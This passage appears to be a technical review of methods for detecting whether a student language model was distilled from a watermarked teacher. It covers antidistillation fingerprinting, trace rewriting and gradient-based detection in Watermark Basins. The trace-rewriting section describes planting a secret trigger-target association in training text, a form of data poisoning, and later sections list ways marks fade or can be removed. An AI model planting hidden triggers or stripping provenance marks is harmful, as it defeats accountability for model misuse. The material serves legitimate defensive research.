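where e_t is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of token t. For a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, K has over ten billion entries, and the software would need a new K at each position.

Xu and colleagues replace K with a constant times the identity matrix. This assumes that every token's score is equally easy to move and that moving one leaves the others where they were. The expression shrinks to r_t − qᵀr. The second term is the same for every token, and adding the same number to all scores changes no probabilities, so they drop it. What remains is

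Δ_t = q_t · (I[t ∈ S] − L).

The only input is the proxy's ordinary next-token probabilities, which one pass through the proxy provides.

The approximation is exact if training changes only the proxy's last linear layer. That layer computes the scores as z = Wh + b, where h is its input. Each token has its own row of W and its own entry in b, so the gradients of different tokens' scores never overlap, and they all have the same squared length, |h|² + 1.

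Real fine-tuning, including in these experiments, also changes lower layers that all tokens share, so a step that raises the score of "big" probably raises that of "large" too, and the assumption fails. The formula also describes one training step at one position, but a student in the maths experiment took more than 900 steps before anyone tested it on other text. The derivation makes the formula plausible, but the formula's usefulness depends on the experimental results.

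### One choice of word

Suppose the proxy gives four candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and that the first and last are green. Then L = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The first token gets a perturbation of 0.5 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.225, and the second gets 0.3 × (0 − 0.55) = −0.165.

To see the effect on the text, suppose also that the teacher gives the four tokens the same probabilities as the proxy and that λ is 5. The total green share is then 87 percent. An ordinary green list with a uniform boost of δ = 1.73 gives the same total but divides it differently among the green tokens.

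| Token | List | Probability before | Δ | After fingerprinting | After uniform boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | 50% | 0.225 | 84% | 79% |
| B | Red | 30% | −0.165 | 7% | 8% |
| C | Red | 15% | −0.0825 | 5% | 4% |
| D | Green | 5% | 0.0225 | 3% | 8% |

The uniform boost multiplies the weight of every green token by the same factor, so the unlikely token D becomes more common. Fingerprinting gives almost all of its boost to A, which was already the best choice, and D becomes rarer than before. Since unlikely tokens are more often mistakes, fingerprinting should hurt the answers less than the uniform boost does.

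The difference is largest where the teacher is almost certain. The example in the theory section used δ = 2, but Xu and colleagues needed values from 5 to 7.5 for the ordinary green list in their maths experiments. At δ = 7, the boost multiplies a green token's weight by about 1,100. If the correct digit is red and has a probability of 99.9 percent, and a wrong digit is green and has a probability of 0.1 percent, the boost raises the wrong digit's probability to 52 percent. Fingerprinting at λ = 256, which Xu and colleagues treat as a comparable strength, raises it only to 0.17 percent.

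That protection does not extend far. If the wrong green token starts at 10 percent, either method at these strengths makes the teacher write it almost every time. (Both calculations assume just two candidates, a temperature of 1 and a proxy that agrees with the teacher.)

### How the experiments worked

The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either Qwen2.5-3B, meaning the owner had guessed the student's model correctly, or Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The teacher answered all 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 8,192 prompts from OASST1, a collection of conversations with an assistant.

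A later test covered code. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, solved 674 small programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The 3B version of the same model was both the proxy and one of the two students. The other student was the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B.

In every run, half the vocabulary was green and the window was the two preceding tokens. The students trained with LoRA on the marked answers, for one epoch on maths and conversation and three on code.

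To test a student, Xu and colleagues had the teacher write fresh answers to the same prompts, then cut these answers at many points to obtain contexts. They call this evaluation unsupervised because the tester does not have the student's training text. The tester still has to know which prompts the student's developer sent, which an outside auditor would have to guess. Xu and colleagues also ran a supervised evaluation on the student's exact training text, as an upper limit on what a tester could achieve. They ran each evaluation once with the student's token probabilities and once with only the text it returned.

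Each task had its own measure of the teacher's quality. For maths it was the share of correct final answers, and for code it was mainly the share of programs that ran and passed their tests. For conversation, Xu and colleagues measured how improbable the marked text was under the unmarked teacher, which reflects fluency more than helpfulness.

### The trade-off curve

Results at a single strength are little help in judging a marking method, because anyone can get a clearer trace by accepting worse answers. Xu and colleagues therefore ran each method at many strengths and plotted the teacher's answer quality against the p-value of the test on the student. The better method gives lower p-values at the same quality.

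In the unsupervised evaluation, fingerprinting had a better curve than the ordinary green list on all three tasks, with both students, and with or without access to probabilities. In the main comparison, on GSM8K, the p-value at equal teacher accuracy was 0.01 with fingerprinting and 0.09 with the green list. Kirchenbauer and Goldstein, who co-wrote the paper, had helped invent the green list, so they probably set up the baseline carefully.

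The ninefold drop in p-value, from 0.09 to 0.01, is equivalent to testing only 1.9 times as many contexts, because the logarithm of the p-value in the green-share test is proportional to the number of contexts. The fingerprint therefore roughly halved the number of queries the tester needed. Equivalently, the student's excess of green tokens was about 38 percent larger.

The paper claims in its abstract to offer stronger detection "with minimal impact on utility". Judging that impact requires the teacher's accuracy without any mark. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) measured this at 88.76 percent for the same teacher in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They used a cleaned-up version of the GSM8K test set, while Xu and colleagues used the training problems and cut answers off at 512 tokens, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

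| Strength (fingerprint λ / green list δ) | Accuracy with fingerprint | Accuracy with green list |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 89% | 89% |
| 64 / 5 | about 80% | about 80% |
| 140 / 6 | 67% | 66% |
| 172 / 6.5 | about 60% | about 60% |
| 256 / 7 | 52% | 47% |
| 384 / 7.5 | about 40% | about 40% |

At the weakest of these settings, the teacher loses around nine points and the published examples read normally. But the detailed checks of detection all use stronger marks. At λ = 140 the teacher gets a third of the problems wrong, about three times as many as without a mark. At λ = 256 it gets nearly half wrong. One published example at the strongest setting concerns a garden with 25 roses, 40 tulips and 35 daisies, and asks what percentage of the flowers are not roses. The fingerprinted teacher answered 28.63 percent and the green-list teacher 95. (The answer is 75.)

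No company could sell a reasoning model that had lost 20 or 30 points of accuracy on school maths. Calling the loss "minimal" is fair only in comparison with the ordinary green list, which does worse and is the only other marking method tested. Distortion-free schemes, which avoid much of the quality loss, might have been harder to beat.

The experiments were small, however, which probably makes the loss in answer quality look larger than it would be in practice. With answers capped at 512 tokens, the maths students were trained on at most 3.8 million tokens of marked text, for a single pass, against 14 million in the Sander experiments described earlier. A rival who collected far more text would pick up a stronger trace at any given λ, so the owner could lower λ.

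### Marking only the suspicious customers

Xu and colleagues expect an owner to apply the fingerprint only to streams of requests that look like distillation, so ordinary customers would still get normal answers. A student's training data would then mix marked and unmarked text from the same teacher.

They tested such mixtures on GSM8K at the 52 percent setting, with a green-list teacher at 47 percent for comparison, and trained ten students for each mixture. Both traces faded as the marked share fell. The fingerprint was easier to detect over most of the range, but at the smallest marked shares neither method left much to find. This matters because a distiller who spreads requests over many accounts may get most of them past the owner's filters, and the tester then needs far more contexts to find the trace.

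Selective marking also shifts the loss in answer quality onto the accounts under suspicion. A legitimate customer whose heavy use resembles distillation would get a teacher that fails about half of its maths problems. A real distiller might also notice the drop in quality. Where correct answers are known, as in school maths, the distiller can check the teacher's answers and discard the wrong ones, and would quickly see how many there were.

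The effect on the student's own performance also matters, because a developer who sees the student learn badly can tell that something is wrong with the data. When the student was the same model as the proxy, even a strong fingerprint barely lowered its accuracy on the GSM8K test set, while the ordinary green list lowered it noticeably. With the Llama student, fingerprinting still gave a better combination of student accuracy and p-value than the green list in the unsupervised evaluation, but not in the supervised one.

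### Whether p = 0.01 could support an accusation

Taken at face value, a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence. The company in the earlier example screens 1,000 released models, so a threshold of 0.01 would lead to about ten false accusations.

The p-value of 0.01 is too pessimistic, though, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For sampled text, the exact binomial calculation gives about 0.001, so the company should expect to accuse roughly one innocent developer. The p-value also depends on the number of contexts tested. If further contexts resemble the first ones, doubling the number squares the p-value, so 0.01 becomes 0.0001. Each extra context requires only one sampled token, but the tester is limited by the supply of contexts that end in different windows and resemble the student's training data.

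Xu and colleagues ran a more useful experiment to measure how many students would escape detection. The teacher's accuracy was 67 percent with the fingerprint and 66 percent with the green list. They trained 100 students on text from each marked version and another 100 on unmarked text from the same teacher. In the hardest case, the student was a Llama model, the owner had guessed Qwen, and the tester saw only text. At a threshold low enough to flag none of the unmarked students, the test caught 55 percent of the fingerprinted students and 24 percent of the green-list ones.

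More than doubling the number of detections is a real improvement, but the test still missed 45 percent of the fingerprinted students, even though every answer in their training data carried the fingerprint. Zero false positives in 100 also doesn't establish a rate of zero, since a test with a true false-positive rate of 3 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. The owner's real protection against making false accusations is the proof behind the p-value, which may require a stricter threshold than the one used here. The lowest Hoeffding p-value among 100 innocent models would typically be about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.01 would probably have caught fewer than 55 percent of the fingerprinted students.

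The owner also cannot control how the rival trains. Xu and colleagues repeated the 52 percent experiment with other fine-tuning methods, using ten students for each. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision. The table shows typical p-values (geometric means) for a tester who sees only text.

| How the student trained | Fingerprint | Ordinary green list |
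|---|---|---|
| LoRA, once through the data | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| All weights, once | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| All weights, three times | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Fingerprinting does better in every row. But for students that updated all their weights, the number of passes through the data changed the typical p-value by a factor of several hundred, while the choice of marking method changed it by a factor of about 5 in one case and 800 in the other. The same fingerprint can give convincing evidence against one rival and almost none against another that trained less. Most of these typical p-values are also higher than the headline 0.01, even though the teacher was failing nearly half its problems. With a teacher close to its normal accuracy, reaching the same p-value would take a longer test or a student that trained on more text.

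### What the proxy costs to run

The proxy has to run alongside the teacher for every token, which Xu and colleagues count as one additional pass through the proxy. The computation in a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a three-billion-parameter proxy adds about 40 percent to the computation of a seven-billion-parameter teacher. For a teacher that uses hundreds of billions of parameters per token, the same proxy would add about 1 percent or less, though it also has to process each prompt and run fast enough not to slow the teacher down.

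The proxy's probabilities must also be for the same tokens as the teacher's scores, because the software adds one model's numbers to the other's. This is simplest if the two models share a tokenizer, and in these experiments both came from the Qwen family. A model owner with its own tokenizer would probably use one of its own smaller models as the proxy, and that model might resemble a rival's student less than Qwen2.5-3B resembles Llama-3.2-3B.

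### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Ma and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy differently. Their teacher writes its reasoning normally, and a second model rewrites the whole text before the customer sees it. One version of this rewrite makes the text less useful for training students, and the other marks it.

In the spoiling version, the rewriting model is instructed to make the reasoning less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. Another language model proposes candidate instructions. The researchers train several proxy students on text rewritten under each one, measure how much accuracy the students lose, and use the scores to guide the next round of proposals. Students trained on text rewritten under the final instruction scored below 20 percent on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems, with losses of up to 61 percent compared with training on clean text. More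 capable students lost more. Paraphrasing the text before training made the losses worse.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH. But the rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher, and it corrected the teacher's mistakes. The owner of a leading model has no stronger model to rewrite its answers. With a rewriter no better than the teacher, the gain would presumably vanish, and the owner would still pay to generate each answer twice.

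In the marking version, the rewriter inserts a secret "trigger = target" association into 10 percent of the answers. The tester later gives the suspect the trigger and looks for the target. The teacher solved 91 percent of the GSM8K problems under this scheme, slightly more than without it. With 20 queries, the tester found the association in at least 99 percent of attempts for each of three students. With five queries, the rate was at least 98 percent for two of them but 55 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. False alarms occurred in at most 2 percent of attempts.

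On these numbers, trace rewriting has a much higher detection rate than fingerprinting and does much less damage to answer quality, but the two sets of rates measure different things. Xu and colleagues trained a new student for each of their 100 trials, so their rates include random variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues drew new test prompts for each of their 100 trials, so their rates show how consistently a given student reveals the association. Those rates don't show how often a hundred different students would learn it, or how many kinds of models not distilled from the teacher would produce the target by accident. Their mark is also a readable statement in the text. They assume that the student's developer does not know what to look for, so they tested three countermeasures that don't require that knowledge, including removing the tokens around every equals sign. The mark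 survived all three, and the students got worse at maths.

### How much two student families show

According to the abstract, antidistillation fingerprinting works "even when the student model's architecture is unknown". The evidence is one mismatched pair, a Qwen proxy with a Llama student, plus the instruction-tuned versions of both families in the code test. Savani and colleagues had used the same pair for their earlier method, so its success with an unfamiliar student adds little independent support.

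Llama-3.2-3B has a different tokenizer from the proxy and learned from different data, yet it still picked up more of the fingerprint than of the ordinary green list. But both models are transformers with about three billion parameters. The experiments include no student much larger than the proxy, none that routes each token through only part of its network, and none that isn't a transformer.

Fingerprinting should leave some trace even when the proxy is a poor guess, because the formula gives every green token a positive perturbation and every red token a negative one, whatever probabilities the proxy supplies. The text therefore still favors green tokens. But a bad proxy makes the teacher err on tokens that teach the real student little, so the owner gets less evidence for the same loss of accuracy. As a result, fingerprinting did about as well as the ordinary green list in the supervised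 evaluation with a mismatched student.

Whether the ordinary green list can be detected may also depend on the student's family. Ma and colleagues tried it on the same teacher, at a strength that lowered the teacher's accuracy to 71 percent. With 20 queries, they detected it in 88 percent of attempts on a Qwen student and in none on two Llama students, one of which had eight billion parameters. Twenty queries is very few for a statistical test of this kind, and thousands might have revealed a trace in the Llama models too. Gu and colleagues had a more encouraging result, finding that a change of tokenizer and model family made little difference, but two families are too few to settle which result is typical. *Watermark Basins* tried one watermark on 24 student architectures.

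## Controlled experiments: one watermark across 24 student architectures

In 2024, Sander and colleagues showed that student models inherit a language model's watermark, and they built a detector that later researchers have tried to beat. The detector counts how many of the suspect's tokens the watermark key favours, and this count does not depend on the suspect's architecture.

The tester's access matters much more. In the main experiment, the Llama 2 teacher described earlier generated text with a green-list watermark that used a two-token window and a strong bias (δ = 3). The students trained on mixtures of the teacher's watermarked and unwatermarked text. The table gives the watermarked share of the training data and the test's p-value.

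| The tester can use | With the student's own training text | With similar text only |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's weights | 1% marked, p below 10^−30 | 5% marked, p below 10^−5 |
| Text from the suspect | 1% marked, p below 10^−10 | 10% marked, p about 10^−5 |

The last cell applies to a company that suspects a closed rival of using anonymous accounts to distill its model. That cell's result requires about 1.5 million tokens of output from the suspect model, or roughly 10,000 answers.

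The watermark was also easier to detect when people, rather than the teacher, had written the unmarked text. With 10 percent of the data marked, a tester with the weights got a p-value of 10^−32 when people had written the rest, and about 10^−15 when the same teacher had written it without a mark. Sander and colleagues suspect that human writing shares fewer word sequences with the marked text, so it interferes less with what the student learned from that text.

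The marked text did not visibly harm the students. Their average score on four tests stayed between 15.5 and 15.9 percent at every reported share of marked text. This is a weak check, though, because the base model already scored 15.7 percent before this training.

The researchers trained one student per setting and repeated the test on fresh text. Their p-values show how strong the evidence against a given student can be, but not what share of students the test would detect.

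### Window size and subject matter

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Watermarks Be Used to Detect Large Language Model Intellectual Property Infringement*, measured two of the main obstacles for a tester who sees only text. They fine-tuned a student on programming answers from a watermarked teacher and computed z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations the green-token count is above its expected value. With a window of one, the student's answers scored 5.6 on its own training prompts, 5.1 on new programming prompts and 1.2 (p = 0.11) on general prompts.

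Widening the window was just as damaging. On new programming prompts, the z-score was 5.1 with a window of one, 2.1 with two, 1.2 with three and 0.2 with four.

With short windows, as with a fixed green list, a few very common words can push the natural share of green tokens away from the 25 percent that the test assumes. Under an unlucky key, a clean model can then exceed the threshold, or a real student can stay below it.

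Zhao and colleagues correct for this by measuring the share of green tokens in text from other, unwatermarked models. They also use these models to choose prompts that produce varied answers, since short or repetitive answers weakened the signal. The resulting detector, LIDet, distinguished students from clean models with over 90 percent accuracy on prompts outside the training subject. That figure is hard to compare with detection rates measured at a strict false-positive rate, and 90 percent accuracy would not be enough to support an accusation.

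### A watermark with little loss of quality

The experiments so far used biasing watermarks, which make the teacher's text worse. In 2026, Sander and colleagues tested whether students also inherit distortion-free watermarks. One of these was TextSeal, their variant of Gumbel-max that switches randomly between two keys.

TextSeal did almost no measurable harm to the teacher. Qwen 3.5-27B averaged 70.6 percent on 12 benchmarks with and without the watermark at its usual temperature. At a higher temperature, it averaged 69.1 percent with the watermark and 69.3 percent without it. Its score on one programming test fell by almost four points, which the researchers traced to missing import lines. The loss did not recur when they repeated the test with several keys. When people compared 6,000 pairs of answers from another model, they preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unmarked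 one in 620, with no clear preference in the rest. Antidistillation fingerprinting, by contrast, lowered its teacher's maths accuracy by about nine points even at a weak setting.

Each person saw only one marked answer per question, so the comparison could not reveal any loss of variety.

For the distillation test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems under each of three watermarks, all with a window of three, and once without a watermark. The researchers discarded solutions that were wrong, unfinished or repetitive. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the remaining solutions and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, which was 64.5 percent before training.

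| Teacher's watermark | Solutions kept | Student's accuracy | p-value for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | |
| SynthID | 2,408 | 75.2% | 10^−14 |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 10^−25 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 10^−36 |

Students of watermarked teachers performed as well as the student of the unwatermarked teacher. The Gumbel-max watermark reduced the number of usable solutions by a sixth because generation kept getting stuck in loops. When every student received the same amount of text, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

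These p-values come from conditions very favourable to detection. The tester had the student's weights and fed it the exact solutions it had trained on, and teacher and student both came from the Qwen family. The experiment shows that a mark with a window of three can pass to a student without reducing either model's accuracy. It does not show whether someone who sees only the student's text could detect the mark.

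### A direction in the student's weights

Several of the same Meta researchers studied that problem in *Watermark Basins*, released in October 2026. They started with a student whose weights they could inspect.

They fine-tuned one base model twice with the same prompts and the same recipe, first on marked solutions from a teacher and then, starting afresh, on unmarked ones. Each run shifts the weights by some vector; call these vectors Δ_marked and Δ_clean. Both include whatever the model needs to learn maths. To isolate the rest, the researchers subtracted from Δ_marked the part that points along Δ_clean:

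Δ_wm = Δ_marked − (⟨Δ_marked, Δ_clean⟩ / |Δ_clean|²) · Δ_clean.

They then moved the marked student's weights step by step in both directions and ran an open-weight watermark test at each point. A short step along Δ_wm destroyed the evidence of the mark, but the evidence survived much longer steps along Δ_clean. They call the region where the mark remains detectable a watermark basin. If ordinary further training mostly moves a student along Δ_clean, the mark should survive it.

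The map comes from a single student trained under a single key, and Δ_wm may include differences the watermark did not cause. Even an unmarked teacher generates different solutions when run twice on the same prompts, so two students trained on those solutions would end up with somewhat different weights. Comparing a second unmarked student with the first would have shown how much of Δ_wm is ordinary variation.

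### Turning text into gradients

A tester who sees only text cannot compute Δ_wm. The black-box method in *Watermark Basins* instead uses a probe model, a fixed model under the tester's control, and measures how training on a given text would change it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the tester computes

g(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that the probe gives the answer. The gradient g is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. Texts from any two models become vectors in the same space, even if the models have nothing else in common. The test has four stages.

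1. **Preparing the probe.** The tester adds a LoRA adapter to Qwen2.5-3B, trains it briefly on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher and then freezes it. A random projection that roughly preserves angles compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.
2. **Building a reference for each key.** The teacher answers 512 maths prompts under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys. The average gradient of the answers under key k is Δ_k.
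3. **Removing what clean models share.** Forty-three public models that never saw the watermark answer maths prompts at three temperatures. The tester finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most and removes these from every vector.
4. **Ranking the real key.** The suspect answers 1,900 new prompts, and the tester averages the gradients of these answers to get Δ_sus. The score for key k is the cosine of the angle between what remains of Δ_sus and Δ_k. The p-value comes from the real key's rank among the decoys, as in the test described earlier.

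If U is the matrix whose columns are the 100 shared directions, the last two stages amount to

S(k) = cos( (I − UUᵀ)Δ_sus , (I − UUᵀ)Δ_k ).

Stage 3 is necessary because all the texts are maths answers, so their gradients point in similar directions under every key. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent and a window of one, removing the shared directions raised the detection rate from 70 to 92 percent. It also made the false-positive rates of different keys much more alike.

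The gradient test uses every position in the suspect model's answers, whereas token counting needs the suspect to repeat windows from marked text. The gradient test probably also benefits from near matches, since similar contexts tend to change a model's weights in similar ways.

Running the teacher under 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor. Testing each suspect then takes about 1.6 hours. The owner can reuse the references for any number of suspects but has to rebuild them for a new teacher or probe. An outside auditor could not build them without the owner's help.

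### What the test found in 1,200 students

The main experiment again used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with TextSeal as the teacher, and 1,900 correct solutions as training data. The students started from 24 models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The researchers trained 1,200 students for each window size, 50 from each starting model. They ran both tests on the same student answers. These are the pooled detection rates.

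| Window | Gradient test, 1% false positives | Token counting, 1% | Gradient test, 0.1% | Token counting, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1.3% |

Widening the window from one token to three eliminates less than half of the gradient test's detections but nearly all of token counting's. An owner who prefers a window of three for other reasons, such as fewer loops, would therefore still catch a good share of students with the gradient test.

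The pooled rates hide large differences between models. The next table uses a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent throughout, and its accuracy figures are for students trained with a window of three.

| Student's starting model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Gradient test, window 1 | Gradient test, window 3 | Token counting, window 1 | Token counting, window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 90% | 100% | 92% | 2% | 0% |
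| Qwen3-8B-Base | 87% | 74% | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84% | 100% | 66% | 42% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 39% | 98% | 44% | 16% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Base | 18% | 56% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Base | 6% | 7% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M-Base | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

### Whether learning the task decides detection

*Watermark Basins* concludes that detection depends on whether a student learned the task, not on its architecture. If so, a distiller could avoid detection only by giving up the ability it wanted from the teacher. Across the 24 models, the rank correlation between final accuracy and detection at a window of three is about 0.9, which fits the paper's conclusion.

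The Llama results follow the same pattern. The gradient test flagged 66 percent of students based on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 68 and 70 percent of students based on two Qwen models of similar accuracy. Students based on Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better at maths than those based on the smallest Qwen models, and the test flagged them more often.

Qwen3-8B-Base is an exception. At a window of three, the test missed 76 percent of its students, even though they solved 87 percent of the GSM8K problems. Qwen3-8B-Instruct has the same architecture and nearly the same final accuracy, but the test missed only 8 percent of its students. Neither architecture nor accuracy explains this gap, so the cause is probably how the two models were trained before distillation. Similar pairs of smaller Qwen models show no such gap.

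Final accuracy is also a poor measure of what a student learned from the teacher, because a model like Qwen3-8B-Instruct could probably solve most of these problems before distillation. The paper gives the starting accuracy only for Qwen2.5-3B, which improved from 48.5 to 69 percent. For the other models, a high score might mean that the student learned a lot, or that it was already good at maths and writes the kind of long, coherent solution that the test can use.

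The choice of models makes the claim about architecture hard to test. Fifteen of the 24 starting models, along with the teacher and the probe, are Qwen models or derived from them. At a window of three, the test caught 59 percent of the Qwen-based students and 22 percent of the others. Much of that gap reflects ability, because the Gemma and SmolLM2 students hardly learned to solve the problems. The experiment therefore can't show how often the test would catch a capable student from either family.

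The probe's family seems to matter less. With 100 students based on Qwen2.5-3B, a window of three and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, Qwen probes detected 69 to 89 percent of them and Llama probes 67 to 72 percent. A Gemma probe detected 57 percent, and a SmolLM2 probe, which has a much smaller vocabulary, detected 34 percent. But the researchers did not repeat this comparison with students from other families. All 24 student architectures are transformers that use all their parameters for every token, while many large commercial models are bigger than any of them and route each token through only part of the network.

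The two tests can fail on different students. With a window of one, token counting detected 88 percent of the Gemma-2-2B students, while the gradient test detected only 7 percent. An owner could run both tests and halve the threshold for each to keep the total false-positive rate the same.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) objects that a related test, for benchmark questions that leaked into training data, requires the marking model and the suspect to share a tokenizer. Gemma's tokenizer differs from the teacher's, but re-tokenizing the suspect's answers was enough for the test to work here.

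### How strong the competing test was

The 29 percent for token counting understates what the method can do, because a better version of the test gives more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible next words. On 50 students based on Qwen2.5-3B, this weighting raised the detection rate from 28 to 60 percent at a window of one and from 6 to 40 percent at a window of two, with 0.1 percent false positives. The gradient test still caught 98 percent at a window of two. At a window of three and the strictest threshold, token counting stayed at 2 percent even with the weighting, compared with 84 percent for the gradient test.

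Token counting also worked best on about half a million tokens of the suspect model's text and became less sensitive with more, but the main comparison used about a million. The paper describes the 2024 detector as the only earlier one for this setting, which omits Zhao and colleagues' LIDet.

The choice of teacher also changed the comparison. Using a window of three, the researchers distilled Qwen2.5-3B from four teachers and measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

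| Teacher | Gradient test | Token counting |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 30% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88% | 1% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 64% |

Token counting thus did worst on the teacher used in the main experiment. The method's success seems to depend on how repetitively the students write. Students of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 92 percent of their two-word contexts, compared with 65 percent for students of gpt-oss-120B. The rows are not strictly comparable, because students of the three other teachers went through the training data eight times instead of three.

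The gradient test needs new reference answers for each new watermark, but not a new statistical formula. In the same setting, it detected all students when the teacher's watermark was Gumbel-max, 78 percent when it was SynthID, and 34 percent when it was an ordinary green list at δ = 2. The green list, the hardest of the three to detect, is also the only one that lowers the quality of the teacher's text.

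### False positives under a particular key

The rank test guarantees its false-positive rate on average over randomly drawn keys, but an owner uses only one key. The researchers checked 1,000 keys against 129 sets of answers from clean models, with a threshold that should flag 5 percent. The typical key flagged 4 percent. One key in twenty flagged 12 percent or more, and the worst flagged between 23 and 26 percent, depending on the window. Chance explains some of this spread, but if all the keys were equally reliable, the worst would rarely exceed 14 percent. An owner should therefore find out how often its own key flags public models before it accuses anyone.

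A check on 129 sets of answers can't confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 percent, so only the proof supports that rate. With 999 decoys, the p-value can't fall below 0.001, and a threshold of 0.001 still allows about one false accusation per 1,000 innocent models. Lowering the minimum to 0.0001 would take 9,999 decoys and about 4,500 hours of computing.

### Guessing what the student was trained on

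In the main experiment, the tester knew which collection of maths problems the training prompts came from and which system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes each question) they used, and the test prompts used both. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the system prompt and used prompts on other subjects. They rebuilt both tests for each subject and applied them to the same 100 students. The table shows detection rates at a 1 percent false positive rate.

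| Test prompts | Gradient test, window 1 | Gradient test, window 3 | Token counting, window 1 | Token counting, window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same maths collection | 100% | 83% | 49% | 12% |
| MATH | 74% | 38% | 49% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 14% | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Programming | 5% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| General chat | 1% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The choice of problems matters a great deal, even within maths. The gradient test missed most students on GSM8K, which consists of simpler school problems. Token counting outperformed the gradient test on programming prompts with a window of one. The new system prompt also reduced detection at the strictest threshold, 0.1 percent false positives. With a window of three, the test detected 45 percent of students on the original collection, compared with 88 percent in a similar group when the instruction matched.

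An owner who doesn't know which subject a rival wanted to learn from the teacher can test several subjects and combine the results. Sander and colleagues suggested doing this across languages in 2024, for a tester who doesn't know the language of the training data. They used Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values into one, and the strong result in the right language was enough to make the combined p-value tiny. The gradient test's p-values can't go below 0.001, so a strong result in one subject would stand out less among several weak ones.

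### How much marked text the student needs

The remaining experiments mostly used Qwen2.5-3B as the student, with a window of three and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The gradient test did no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the 1,900 training solutions were watermarked. It detected more than 90 percent of students once 75 percent of the solutions were watermarked. A developer that combines text from several teachers could easily stay below 10 percent without trying to evade detection.

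The 2024 experiments found evidence with a marked share of 10 percent, but they used a stronger, biasing watermark and a window of two. *STAMP Your Content* shows that dilution can make token counting fail. It inserted marked benchmark questions four times each into 2 billion tokens of training text, with a shared tokenizer and a window of two, and token counting gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13.

The rank of the student's LoRA adapter, which sets how many parameters the adapter has, mattered almost as much. The gradient test detected 16 percent of students at rank 16 and all 50 at rank 512. The main experiments used rank 512, but many developers use much smaller adapters to save memory, so the main results may overstate detection rates for their models. Training for one pass instead of three had a smaller effect, and the test still detected 78 percent of students.

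A teacher that writes at a lower temperature picks its most likely words more often, so the watermark has less influence on which words it picks. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and with a window of three, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the gradient test's detection rate from 88 to 22 percent. With a window of one and the same false positive rate, the gradient test still caught 99 percent of students at temperature 0.5, while token counting caught 2 percent.

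### Changes after distillation

Light compression made little difference. Storing the student's weights as 8-bit numbers, or setting the smallest 10 percent of them to zero, lowered the gradient test's performance by at most three percentage points. Stronger compression usually made detection harder, but it also lowered the students' accuracy on GSM8K from 71 percent to between 29 and 61 percent. Some 4-bit methods preserve accuracy much better than the two in this experiment, and a student compressed that way might give different results.

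After further reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, every student was still detectable at a 5 percent false-positive rate. About half were still detectable with a window of three and the 0.1 percent threshold. Each experiment used only 10 to 20 students. The training also changed the weights about 10 to 100 times less than the fine-tuning described next, so these results don't show what a long reinforcement-learning run would do.

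Further fine-tuning on clean text nearly removed the signal from the students' answers. Before this fine-tuning, the gradient test with a window of one detected every student at a 5 percent false-positive rate. It detected only 3 percent after fine-tuning on reasoning in other subjects, no better than chance, and 33 percent after fine-tuning on maths in several languages. Token counting detected more, at 39 and 63 percent. The students' accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5 and 7 points, so they escaped detection without losing the ability they had gained from the teacher. Developers often train a model in several stages, and they could weaken the signal this way without knowing the text was marked. A distiller can also remove an inherited watermark on purpose.

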